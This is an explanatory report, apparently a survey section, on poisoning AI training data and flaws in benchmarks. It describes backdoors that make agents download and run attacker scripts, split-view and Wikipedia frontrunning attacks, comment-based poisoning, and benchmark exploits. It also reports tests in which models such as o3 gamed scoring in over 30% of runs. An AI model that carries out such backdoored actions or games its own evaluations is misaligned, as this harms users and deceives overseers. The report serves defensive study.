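A false fact differs from a nonsense trigger because the corpus usually contains true statements on the same subject, which counteract the poison. Alber and colleagues found that terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most frequent in The Pile, while the names of particular drugs were among the rarest. A false claim about a rarely mentioned drug should therefore need less poison than one about strokes. The fixed-count experiments can't show whether this is true, because they planted behaviours tied to triggers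 that hardly ever appear in clean text.

### Poison that makes an agent act

Many language models now work as agents, which run commands on a computer instead of only writing text. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., October 2026) showed that poison in web text can lead an agent to download a script from an attacker's server and run it. The attacker can rewrite the script at any time, so could use the same backdoor to steal files and later to delete them.

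The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, which comes from Common Crawl. Poison made up 0.1 percent of this data, or about 500,000 short documents. The models then went through the kind of clean training a developer would use: fine-tuning on instructions and terminal commands, preference training for safety, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

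Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document. The first kind was a transcript of a conversation in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the malicious command. The second kind stated in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command, for instance as a remark in a note about a software repair. An AI model wrote the documents on thousands of topics and in dozens of styles, so that they had almost nothing in common except the connection between trigger and command.

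They also compared two triggers. One was a string of ten rare punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page. The other was any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic. Such paths can occur naturally on the victim's machine, so the attacker would not need to plant anything after training.

The table gives the success rates of the prose documents after all stages of training, averaged over three runs.

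| Trigger | Parameters | At least one success in 32 tries | Success on a single try |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the figures for 32 tries, on the grounds that a widely used agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. But repeated tries at the same request help the attacker less than they would if all requests were equally vulnerable. If every try had the same 1.8 percent chance of success, 32 tries would work at least once for 1 − (1 − 0.018)³² = 44 percent of requests. The actual figure was 10.5 percent, so the successes must have clustered on a minority of requests.

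Transcripts were far less effective as poison than prose. With the file path as the trigger, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 tries for only 3.2 percent of requests. With the rare string, it did so for almost none. Hu and colleagues think that clean training easily overwrites a pattern of response but doesn't change a model's supposed knowledge about file paths and commands. Prose is also harder to filter out, since it looks like ordinary technical writing.

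Lowering the dose sharply weakened the attack. Hu and colleagues tested this only with the rare string on the largest model, with a single run at each dose. The success rate in 32 tries fell from 20.0 percent to 0.8 percent with a tenth of the poison, and to 1.4 percent with 2,500 documents, or 0.0005 percent of the corpus. The last two figures are probably too close to rank, but the model never ran the command on the same tasks without the trigger. Nobody yet knows how many documents the more successful file-path attack needs.

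The later stages of clean training did little to weaken the file-path attack. In the largest model, the attack worked for 92.0 percent of requests after fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after preference training and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning.

The difference between the two triggers is harder to interpret because Hu and colleagues tested them on different requests. They tested the rare string on tasks such as finding or sorting files, and deliberately left out requests to download or install something. They tested the file path on requests to set up software, at least one of which asked for a remote setup script. An agent is more likely to run a downloaded script when its user has just asked for one. Unpoisoned models never ran the attacker's command on these requests, so the poison was necessary. But the control requests for the poisoned models did not include setup tasks with other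 file paths, which leaves some doubt about how much of the high success rate is due to the path.

All three models were trained on the same 100 billion tokens with the same poison. The larger models learned this backdoor better, but the results can't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus matters, because neither varied.

### Later tests of the fixed count

The result of Souly and colleagues has held up in one independent test on agents. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and most attempts succeeded only with about 1,000 or more. Success tracked the number of poisoned examples and showed no steady trend with their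 share of the data. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold in these runs, compared with a hundredfold in the earlier fine-tuning experiments.

The requirement was also more than eight times the 90 examples that were enough for the German backdoor. The two experiments differed in several ways, but a complicated action could plausibly take more examples than a change of language. That possibility limits what can be concluded from the field's most quoted number, 250 documents. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that those documents planted only gibberish, in models much smaller than the leading ones, and do not prove that a similar dose could teach a leading model to steal data.

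*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) shows that clean data can matter after all, and sometimes in the attacker's favour. In one fine-tuning experiment, the planted behaviour appeared 70 percent of the time with 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples, but only 26 percent of the time with 150,000 of each. The attacker did better with a thirtieth of the poison. In a simplified mathematical model from the same paper, the effect of a large data set is greatest when the poison makes up a share

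x* = √q / (1 + √q)

of the data, where q is 0 if the clean data have nothing to do with the poison. With q = 0.25, the best share would be a third. The mathematical model fails to explain some of the experiments, including the comparison just described.

With only 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect. The smallest number that worked was about one poisoned example per batch. That minimum probably doesn't apply to every kind of backdoor, because 250 documents spread over the training of a 13-billion-parameter model would be far fewer than one per batch. If it did apply, the number needed would grow with the length of training, contrary to the fixed-count result.

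### One dose and many developers

In every study described here, a single team trained all the models. No team gave one poisoned corpus to several independent developers and counted how many of the finished systems had the backdoor. Souly and colleagues came closest for pretraining, since their 250 documents worked on four model sizes and with every random start. But their models had similar designs, and nobody filtered the poisoned documents out before training.

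The agent experiments suggest that the same dose of poison could affect separate developers' models very differently. When Hu and colleagues trained the model with 1.7 billion parameters three times on equally poisoned data, the file-path attack's success rate in 32 tries ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 percent. Training runs by independent developers would differ in much more than their random starts.

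The documented doses also count only the poisoned documents that a model trains on. Suppose an attacker gets 250 documents into Common Crawl, one developer's filters remove 60 percent of them, and another developer trains on a random tenth of the pages. The first model trains on 100 poisoned documents, too few in the gibberish experiment, and the second on about 25. To reach both, the attacker has to plan for the developer who uses the least, and would need about 2,500 documents for 250 to remain. That is ten times the published dose, but if the attacker can get that many documents into the crawl, they would still be a tiny fraction of its billions of pages.

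## Audits of whether poison can enter public corpora

In the experiments above, researchers put the poison into the corpus themselves. An outsider has to get it there through the public web, usually without knowing which pages a developer will use. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that for some popular data sets an attacker can work out what to change and when, because the makers publish how they build them. They audited ten collections of pictures as well as Wikipedia, and revised their figures in 2024. In July 2026, Graf and colleagues asked a similar question about comment sections on ordinary web pages. Neither team placed any poison on the live web.

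### Data sets that are lists of web addresses

LAION-5B, a collection used to train image generators, covers five billion pictures that would fill several hundred terabytes. Its makers distribute only a web address and a caption for each picture, because storage is expensive and copying other people's pictures raises privacy and copyright problems. Each developer therefore downloads the pictures from the original websites, perhaps years after the makers chose them, and an address may no longer lead to the same picture.

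A website's owner leases its domain name, and if the owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name and decide what its addresses return. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning, because later developers receive a different picture from the one the makers of the data set saw. The attacker can't edit the data set's captions or add addresses to its list.

Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in the ten data sets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and calculated how many pictures a buyer with $1,000 could control. The table gives the results for six of the data sets.

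| Data set | Released | Pictures | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |
| CC-3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |

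Even 0.05 percent of LAION-400M is about 200,000 pictures. Someone spending $60 a year on expired domains could have controlled at least 0.01 percent of the data set, or roughly 41,000 pictures. Older data sets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones can be vulnerable too. Carlini and colleagues checked COYO-700M on the day of its release and found that a buyer with less than $1,000 could already control 0.1 percent of its pictures. Its makers had taken nearly a year to collect the addresses, and some of the domains had expired by then.

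The attack affects only developers who download the pictures after the attacker buys the domains. To see whether anyone still did, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each data set and logged requests for twelve months, answering every request for a picture with an error message. They received about 15 million requests a month, many from search engines and other crawlers. They therefore counted a download only if one IP address requested at least 90 percent of the pictures they controlled from a data set and at least half of its requests concerned that data set. For CC-3M, 64 of 2,401 IP addresses a month met these criteria.

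Even by this strict count, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. The true number is probably higher, because the count misses anyone who spread a download over several internet addresses.

Few people downloaded the billion-picture LAION collections in full, since developers mostly use them as a source for smaller sets. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, consists almost entirely of pictures from LAION-2B-en. Someone who bought a domain listed in the parent collection could therefore also send poisoned pictures to developers who used only the smaller set.

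### What a thousand pictures can do

Carlini and colleagues tested the effect by replacing pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and training a version of CLIP on it. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and it classifies a picture by choosing the class name that matches it most closely.

For each of ten classes, such as "apple", the researchers found 1,000 pictures whose captions mentioned the class and whose domains could be bought cheaply. They replaced these pictures, 0.00025 percent of the data set, with copies of a single unrelated picture. After training, the model put the unrelated picture in the intended class in 60 percent of cases. In a second test, they tried to make a safety filter for the image generator Stable Diffusion reject ten harmless pictures as indecent, and succeeded with nine.

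The damage is narrow, because the model goes wrong on a picture that the attacker chose before training. The success rates also come from a single training run with ten pictures in each test. Still, they show that an attacker can do harm without being able to edit the captions. Earlier research had left this open because it assumed the attacker controlled both the pictures and the captions.

### Checking that the pictures have not changed

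The remedy for split-view poisoning is an old technique, the cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file at all. The data set's makers compute a hash when they first collect each picture and publish the hash next to the picture's web address. A developer's download program computes the hash again and discards any picture that doesn't match.

The check also discards pictures that have changed for innocent reasons, since websites often resize pictures, crop them or save them in another format. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched the originals from 2018. Requiring matching hashes would have discarded 62 percent of the available pictures. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more of them, but attackers know how to alter a picture without changing its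 perceptual hash. COYO-700M came with perceptual hashes.

After Carlini and colleagues warned their makers, six data sets (CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B) began to include cryptographic hashes. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests to their domains, an option to check the hashes. This one change made the protection available to most developers who download the data.

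Developers still have to use the option to check hashes, and in the past they often have not. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one could check them. Three collections released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes. Hashes also protect a picture only after someone computes them. For an old data set, that may be years after the first domains lapsed, unless someone kept the original files.

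The reviewers who accepted the paper for a security conference objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so exposes no new kind of flaw. Carlini and colleagues replied that the checks were missing from every large data set of the past decade. Both points are fair. The flaw is easy to describe and the fix is well known, but the checks discard some pictures, and a model trained on more pictures is usually more accurate, so developers have a reason to omit the checks.

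### Edits timed for a Wikipedia snapshot

Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and a false edit can end up in AI training data even though volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes. Wikipedia forbids crawling of the live site and instead offers complete copies for download. If a copy includes a false edit, every developer who uses that copy gets that edit, even after volunteers have removed it from the live article.

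When Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia, an attacker could predict roughly when an article would be copied, while an edit made at a random time would probably miss the copying. Wikipedia copied its English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month and published the job's progress as it ran. The job took nearly a day and went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed. Carlini and colleagues used the public record of edits to estimate when the job had last copied each article, and from that to predict the next copy. Most of their predictions were right to within about 30 minutes. They call an attack that uses such predictions frontrunning.

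The edit also has to remain in place until the article is copied. Carlini and colleagues studied edits from January 2021 to June 2022 and found that about 32 percent of reversions took more than an hour.

They combined the two measurements to estimate the share of attempted edits that would end up in a snapshot. In simplified form, the estimate is

A = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ,

where N is the number of articles. The score sᵢ is 0 if the edit might come too late, after the job has copied article *i*. Otherwise, sᵢ is the probability that nobody undoes the edit before the latest moment at which the copying could happen. With four articles and scores of 0, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.1, for example, A would be 5 percent.

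The estimate for the English Wikipedia was 6.5 percent. It is much lower than 32 percent because it is cautious, counting an edit only if it was made before the earliest time the page could have been copied and survived until the latest.

The share was higher than in English in 22 of the 35 other languages examined. It ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2 percent. A smaller Wikipedia takes less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict. Language models for smaller languages also tend to depend more on Wikipedia, because there is less other text to train on.

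Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that nobody could falsify 6.5 percent of Wikipedia in this way. An account that made hundreds of thousands of bad edits in a day would soon be blocked. The figure is more useful as a rough chance that one edit to one article will succeed, and an attacker who tried again after each reversion would do better. It also leaves out false statements that no volunteer recognises as false, which will be in the next snapshot whenever they are added.

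### Making the timing harder to exploit

One of the two repairs Carlini and colleagues suggested was for Wikipedia to copy its articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place until the copying finished. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to find vandalism. If the copying lasted 24 hours, random order would protect about 1 − 2.5/24, or 90 percent, of articles from a single edit.

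Alternatively, Wikipedia could delay releasing each snapshot and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime. Volunteers had undone half of the bad edits after five minutes and 90 percent after a day, so a day's delay would leave a fifth as much vandalism in the snapshot. But the snapshot would be slightly older, and someone would have to decide whose corrections to trust. Neither repair helps much with articles that few people read, or with small Wikipedias that have few moderators.

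The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. It has since changed its snapshots, though apparently for other reasons. It stopped making the mid-month snapshot in January 2026 and introduced a new export system, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. The new system's stated aim is to guarantee a level of service, according to another entry on the tracker, *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*.

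An attacker now has one opportunity a month instead of two, but the date is still easy to predict. For example, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *SQL metadata files problem*, two of the database tables that accompany the articles now come out only on the 1st of the month. The developers have no plan to remove the old job that copies the current text of the articles. Carlini and colleagues measured timing only in the old system, so their 6.5 percent figure may not apply to the new exports.

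Developers can also get some help spotting bad edits. In May 2026, the foundation's commercial service, Wikimedia Enterprise, updated its data set of all English and French articles (*Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*). Each article comes with a machine learning model's estimate of how likely editors are to undo the latest revision. A developer could leave out articles with high scores or use earlier versions. But most makers of training corpora still download the plain snapshot and reduce it to text, which discards this kind of information.

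These repairs need something reliable to compare the data with, such as an original picture or a volunteer's correction, and Common Crawl has neither. Carlini and colleagues considered trusting a picture and its caption only if they appear together on many different websites, but left such methods to later work. Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* that poison strong enough to work also leaves a detectable statistical trace. Their test needs a source that was clean at some point, and the proof guarantees only that the test does better than guessing. They tried it on small collections of pictures, such as CIFAR-10, which are very different from a crawl of billions of pages that was never clean.

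### Comments on ordinary web pages

The attacks on picture lists and Wikipedia require the attacker to know exactly which pages a data set will include. Common Crawl supplies far more of the text in today's open corpora, but outsiders cannot be sure which pages it will collect or which ones a developer will keep. Graf and colleagues therefore considered an attacker who posts comments on many pages in the hope that some will end up in the data set. Propagandists already spread messages to human readers in this way.

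They divided the route into three steps and estimated the probability of each:

P(included) = P(page takes comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and found comments on 3.4 percent. They then took stored copies of pages with comments and replaced real comments with poisoned questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. When they ran the program that extracts plain text for the Dolma 3 and DCLM corpora, 71.9 percent of the poisoned comments survived.

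The third step was the hardest to pass. Graf and colleagues used the filters from Dolma 3. Only 28.8 percent of the pages passed the general rules on matters such as length and repetition. Of those, 40.4 percent passed the test for English, and 47.1 percent of the remainder passed the quality test. That leaves 5.5 percent. The probability for the whole route is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13 percent.

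Of 10,000 randomly chosen pages, 340 would accept comments, about 244 would still contain the poisoned comment after text extraction, and 13 would reach the corpus.

The filters did not seem to detect the poison. Poisoned pages survived 5.5 percent of the time and pages with their original comments 7.2 percent, a difference Graf and colleagues did not consider significant. The filters assess each page as a whole, so a short comment on a good article is likely to be kept or discarded with the article.

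In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish. To get that many into the corpus, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated commenting. The feasibility depends partly on how the attacker chooses the pages. Someone who posted only on pages that take comments would need about 6,300, assuming the same survival rates. But a page that displays comments may not accept one from a stranger. In Graf and colleagues' breakdown by comment software, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments allowed posting without an account. Websites may also have spam protection that is invisible in a stored copy, and nobody has tested how many of the comments would get past it.

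The figure of 190,000 pages also combines results for two kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues measured how often short, fluent comments survived filtering. They did not measure this for long strings of gibberish, which filters might remove much more often.

Poison is less likely to survive when developers use a language model to rewrite web text in cleaner prose before training, as some now do. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase several hundred poisoned pages. Random characters survived on 1.2 percent of the pages, a trigger for harmful answers on 6.7 percent, and a fluent claim that one company is better than another on 65.3 percent. Rewriting therefore seems to defend against nonsense triggers much better than against propaganda, most of which survived.

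Adverts were not a usable route for poison. An advertiser can put text on thousands of websites without asking their owners, but Graf and colleagues found no advertising text in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's copies of web pages. About 93 percent of the slots were empty placeholders, because Common Crawl doesn't run the page code that fills them in a browser.

Graf and colleagues then visited 10,000 pages with a browser that does run the code. Most of the adverts appeared in frames whose content the surrounding page cannot read. About 6 percent of the slots contained readable text, but it consisted of Google's own topic suggestions and stray code. They had excluded sponsored articles, which a website's owner chooses and publishes like any other text.

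### Whether the comments change a model

Graf and colleagues trained models of five sizes on web text from Dolma 3, to which they added comments that favoured Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The comments made up 0.1, 0.01 or 0.001 percent of the tokens. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the attacker's chosen company than to an otherwise identical answer favouring its rival. Unpoisoned models did so a little more than half the time.

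After pretraining, each model went through instruction tuning, a further stage of training on clean examples of chat and safe behaviour. The table shows how many percentage points the preference for the attacker's company rose at the highest dose of poison.

| Parameters | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
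| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

The comments affected all the models about equally at first, but instruction tuning removed most of the effect, particularly in the larger ones. The 2.6 points that remained in the largest model could be noise, since there were only 20 test questions for each pair of companies. The comments in these tests were formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When Graf and colleagues used plain text without the user and assistant labels, no effect remained in the largest model after tuning.

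The preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted survived later training only by a lenient standard, so the two studies may disagree less than they seem to. Still, the trend in the table is unfavorable to attackers, because commercial models are far larger than 1.3 billion parameters and go through much more of this training.

The doses were also large for an attacker who posts comments. The biggest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so even the lowest dose, 0.001 percent, was roughly 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of the length used in the survival tests. At a success rate of 0.13 percent per page, the attacker would have to try nearly eight million random pages to get that many comments into the corpus. The lowest dose raised the preference by 11.2 points before instruction tuning and 2.3 points afterwards.

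Attackers might improve these odds by studying the developers' methods. Graf and colleagues note that open projects such as Olmo, DCLM and FineWeb publish their exact sources and filters, so an attacker can rehearse against them. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, telling it each time which ones had passed the Dolma 3 filters, but survival did not significantly improve. Better wording may not help much because the filters' results depend mostly on the rest of the page. Choosing better pages might help, but they did not test that.

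Graf and colleagues could estimate the 5.5 percent only because the Allen Institute had published its filters. They warn that other developers' filters may give different results, but outsiders cannot repeat the calculation for a company that keeps its filters secret.

They suggest that developers remove comments during text extraction or filter them separately from the main text. Developers could also compare successive copies of a page and treat newly added comments with more suspicion. Website owners could require an account to post, which would also reduce ordinary spam.

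### Looking for real attacks

The two audits measured opportunities for poisoning. To find out whether anyone had used one, Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed hands since a data set's release and now returned different pictures. They found one such domain in CC-3M, for which they had the original files. It belonged to a domain-name speculator and returned an advertisement in place of every picture.

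LAION-400M was harder to check because, by the researchers' measure, about 183 million of its 408 million pictures had changed by August 2022. The researchers examined a random sample of a few thousand domains, including the 700 with the most changes, and found nothing malicious. Some owners had changed their own pictures, and other domains were for sale.

This is decent evidence that nobody had carried out a large attack of this kind on those two data sets by the summer of 2022. A small one could have escaped notice, since the test that succeeded six times out of ten needed only 1,000 pictures, which would be hard to find among 183 million innocent changes. The search would also have missed an attacker who broke into a website without buying its domain. Wikipedia records the time of every edit, so a search for suspiciously timed edits should be possible, but Carlini and colleagues did not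 report one.

Some people are now openly trying to poison training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) identified 151 data-poisoning actions among opponents of AI, and another 64 involving tarpits, which trap crawlers in a maze of worthless pages. Most of these actions involved tools that generate text or code, and some of the tools serve their output at public addresses where any crawler can collect it. One tool puts poisoned code into software projects and uploads them to GitHub, the largest site for sharing code.

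These tools are better evidence of intent than anything Carlini and colleagues found, but their output can reach a training set only if crawlers collect it and the developers' filters let it through. A comment can get past the filters because the article above it is good, an advantage that pages made up entirely of generated text lack.

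## Audits of shared benchmarks

A flaw in a benchmark can mislead everyone who compares models by their scores, including companies choosing a product, even though it doesn't change the models themselves. If a model can score well without the skill the benchmark is meant to measure, everyone who relies on the scores makes the same mistake about what the model can do. Training the models on separate data doesn't help, because developers still test them on the same benchmark.

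Poisoners usually want to harm a model's developer or its users. A flawed benchmark often benefits the developer, whose model looks better than it is. But an attacker could use a high score to persuade people to adopt a model with a backdoor.

### Why a matched test misses a backdoor

Developers often make a test set by setting aside a random part of the data they have collected. Such a matched test is a good guide to how the model will handle more data of the same kind, but a poor way to find a backdoor. If a share *q* of the test inputs contain the trigger, then

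measured accuracy = (1 − q) · a + q · b,

where *a* is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs and *b* its accuracy on inputs with the trigger. If no test input contains the trigger, *q* is 0 and the backdoor has no effect on the result.

A random split of poisoned data can favour the poisoned model, because some of the attacker's false labels end up in the test set. Suppose a developer has 100,000 pictures of road signs, and an attacker has put a yellow sticker on 100 of the stop signs and labelled them as speed limit signs. If the developer randomly sets aside 10,000 pictures for testing, about ten of them will have the sticker.

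A clean model and a backdoored model each classify 9,490 of the other 9,990 pictures correctly. The clean model recognises the ten signs with stickers as stop signs, but these answers count as errors, so it scores 94.9 percent. The backdoored model classifies them as speed limit signs and scores 95.0 percent. The two models would do equally well on a separate test without stickers, but anyone with a yellow sticker could make the backdoored model misread a real stop sign.

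A test from another source can show that a model relies on artefacts, as it did with the picture detectors, but it will reveal a backdoor only if it happens to include the trigger.

### The Berkeley audit

In April 2026, a team at the Center for Responsible Decentralized Intelligence, part of the University of California, Berkeley, published an audit of eight benchmarks for AI agents, which it tested with a program that didn't use a language model. Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that the program got near-perfect scores on most of them without solving a single task. The news site Claw Times lists scores of 100 percent on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench, FieldWorkArena and CAR-bench, about 100 percent on WebArena, 98 percent on GAIA and 73 percent on OSWorld.

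SWE-bench gives an agent a report of a real fault in a piece of software, applies the agent's repair, and runs tests to see whether the repair works. The tests run in the same environment as the agent's files, so an agent can add a short configuration file that the testing tool loads automatically and that changes every result to "passed". On Terminal-Bench, the program replaced standard system tools with imitations that passed the tests. FieldWorkArena never compared an agent's answer with the correct one, so an empty reply was enough to pass all 890 tasks, according to the newsletter learnagentic.

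In May, members of the same team described a more general tool, BenchJack, in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They applied it to ten benchmarks, five of which had been in the April audit. BenchJack directs a coding agent to work out how a benchmark runs and scores its tasks, search for eight known classes of flaw, and then write a program that exploits what it has found. The program must start the benchmark in the official way and may use only information and actions available to a model during the test.

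The resulting programs got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten benchmarks and less than 90 percent on the tenth, AgentBench. BenchJack also reported 219 separate flaws, most of which affected either one task or every task in a benchmark.

BenchJack has an advantage over most models under test because it studies the benchmark's code beforehand. The audit therefore shows how high a score is possible without skill, but not how much of any published score came from cheating. *Stop trusting LLM benchmarks*, a blog post by hrbrmstr (2026), goes too far in concluding that the scores measure nothing. Still, models do find ways to cheat without help. Wang, Li and colleagues cite tests by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, in which OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the scoring in more than 30 percent of runs.

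### Faults in the data and faults in the software

Buntz distinguishes the flaws reported in the April audit from contamination, in which a model has seen the test questions during training. Most of the flaws are in the software that runs and scores the tests, so they are weak evidence for Comiter's argument about shared data. The table sorts the main flaws that Wang, Li and colleagues found in the ten benchmarks.

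| Benchmark | Area tested | Main flaw | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | software repair | agent can alter the results | software |
| SWE-bench Pro | software repair | agent shares the scorer's environment and can alter the results | software |
| FrontierSWE | software engineering | agent shares the scorer's environment and can alter the results | software |
| Terminal-Bench | command-line work | agent shares the scorer's environment | software |
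| SkillsBench | coding | agent shares the scorer's environment | software |
| OSWorld | desktop computing | agent can alter the results | software |
| NetArena | network management | scorer runs the agent's text as code | software |
| AgentBench | mixed tasks | scorer runs the agent's text as code | software |
| WebArena | web browsing | agent can reach the answers; scorer matches text loosely | data and software |
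| MLE-Bench | machine learning engineering | agent can reach the answers; scorer mishandles errors | data and software |

Only two of the ten benchmarks have exposed answers as a main flaw. One part of NetArena had the same problem. Its makers had published all 5,000 questions in that part with their answers, so a program could look up each question and copy the answer instead of working it out.

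SWE-bench tasks come from real software projects, whose stored history can include the programmer's eventual fix. The coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 found about a quarter of its correct answers by searching that history, and its score fell from 81.4 to 76.2 percent after someone noticed. The score fell by much less than a quarter, so if the lower score comes from a run without the history, the model could solve most of those problems without searching it. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in early 2026, after finding flawed tests in 59.4 percent of the problems it had audited.

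One correction to the scoring software should protect everyone who installs it, as with OpenSSL, though its makers have to rerun old models to correct published scores. In practice, a single correction often failed. Wang, Li and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark, which stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones when they ran it again. The share of tasks it could exploit fell by more than half on only four benchmarks.

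AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro had sounder designs, and three rounds of patches cut the share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit to below 10 percent on each. The share fell to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, though another attacker might still find exploits there. Patches did little for benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, whose makers would have to change the basic design and move the scoring out of the agent's reach.

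### Leaked questions

Public test questions can get into training data because developers collect so much of the web. To measure how much this raises scores, researchers can write new questions in the style of the old ones and compare models' scores on the two sets. GSM1k, for example, is a new version of GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models did up to 8 percent worse on the new version, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026).

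A simple model gives an idea of how much memorising such a drop implies. If a model has memorised a share *m* of the old questions, and answers new questions correctly with probability *a*, its score on the old test will be

s = m + (1 − m) · a.

If a model has memorised a fifth of a benchmark's questions and gets 60% of the rest right, it scores 68%. An 8-point drop on a new version could therefore come from memorisation, but the new questions could also be slightly harder. The comparison is most convincing when some models do equally well on both versions. The survey describes methods for detecting memorised questions directly as noisy and contested.

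A model that can search the web may find the answers to a benchmark during the test, even if it has never seen the questions before. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested research agents on six sets of medical questions. Many of these questions come from exams, and websites for students often reproduce them with the answers. On one older set, MedMCQA, the main agent found a page with the correct answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited such pages for 60 of 100 questions from another set, MedQA.

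These leaks appear to have raised the scores only slightly. On MedMCQA, the main agent was right 97.5 percent of the time on one large group of questions whose answers it had found, and 84.4 percent of the time when its searches led only towards copies of the benchmark, without revealing the question or the answer. If the same gap held for every leaked question, the leaks would have added about three points to its score. Wang, Zhang and colleagues put the largest increase on any of the six sets at 4 percent. All these comparisons assume that the leaked questions were about as hard as the others, but questions that many websites discuss may well be easier.

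### Publishing only the best score

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, avoids a fixed list of questions. Users type their own prompts, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The operators turn the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking players from the results of their games. On the scale used there, the expected probability that model A beats model B is

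P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A)/400)),

where r_A and r_B are the scores. A lead of 100 points means that A should win 64 percent of the time, and a lead of 17 points means 52 percent.

Developers could test several versions of a model privately and publish the score of only one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4. Each score depends on a limited number of votes, so the highest score reflects luck as well as quality. If all 27 versions were equally good and luck gave each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score would on average be about 20 points too high.

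Singh and colleagues tried this on the real leaderboard by entering two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

LMArena's operators disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary chance. That is true, but a developer with many entries can exploit chance. Their better argument was that a model receives fresh votes after its release, which gradually correct a lucky start. They estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as more votes come in.

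Others were also right to criticise a simulation in which private testing raised the top score by about 100 points, because the result depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for twenty in another.

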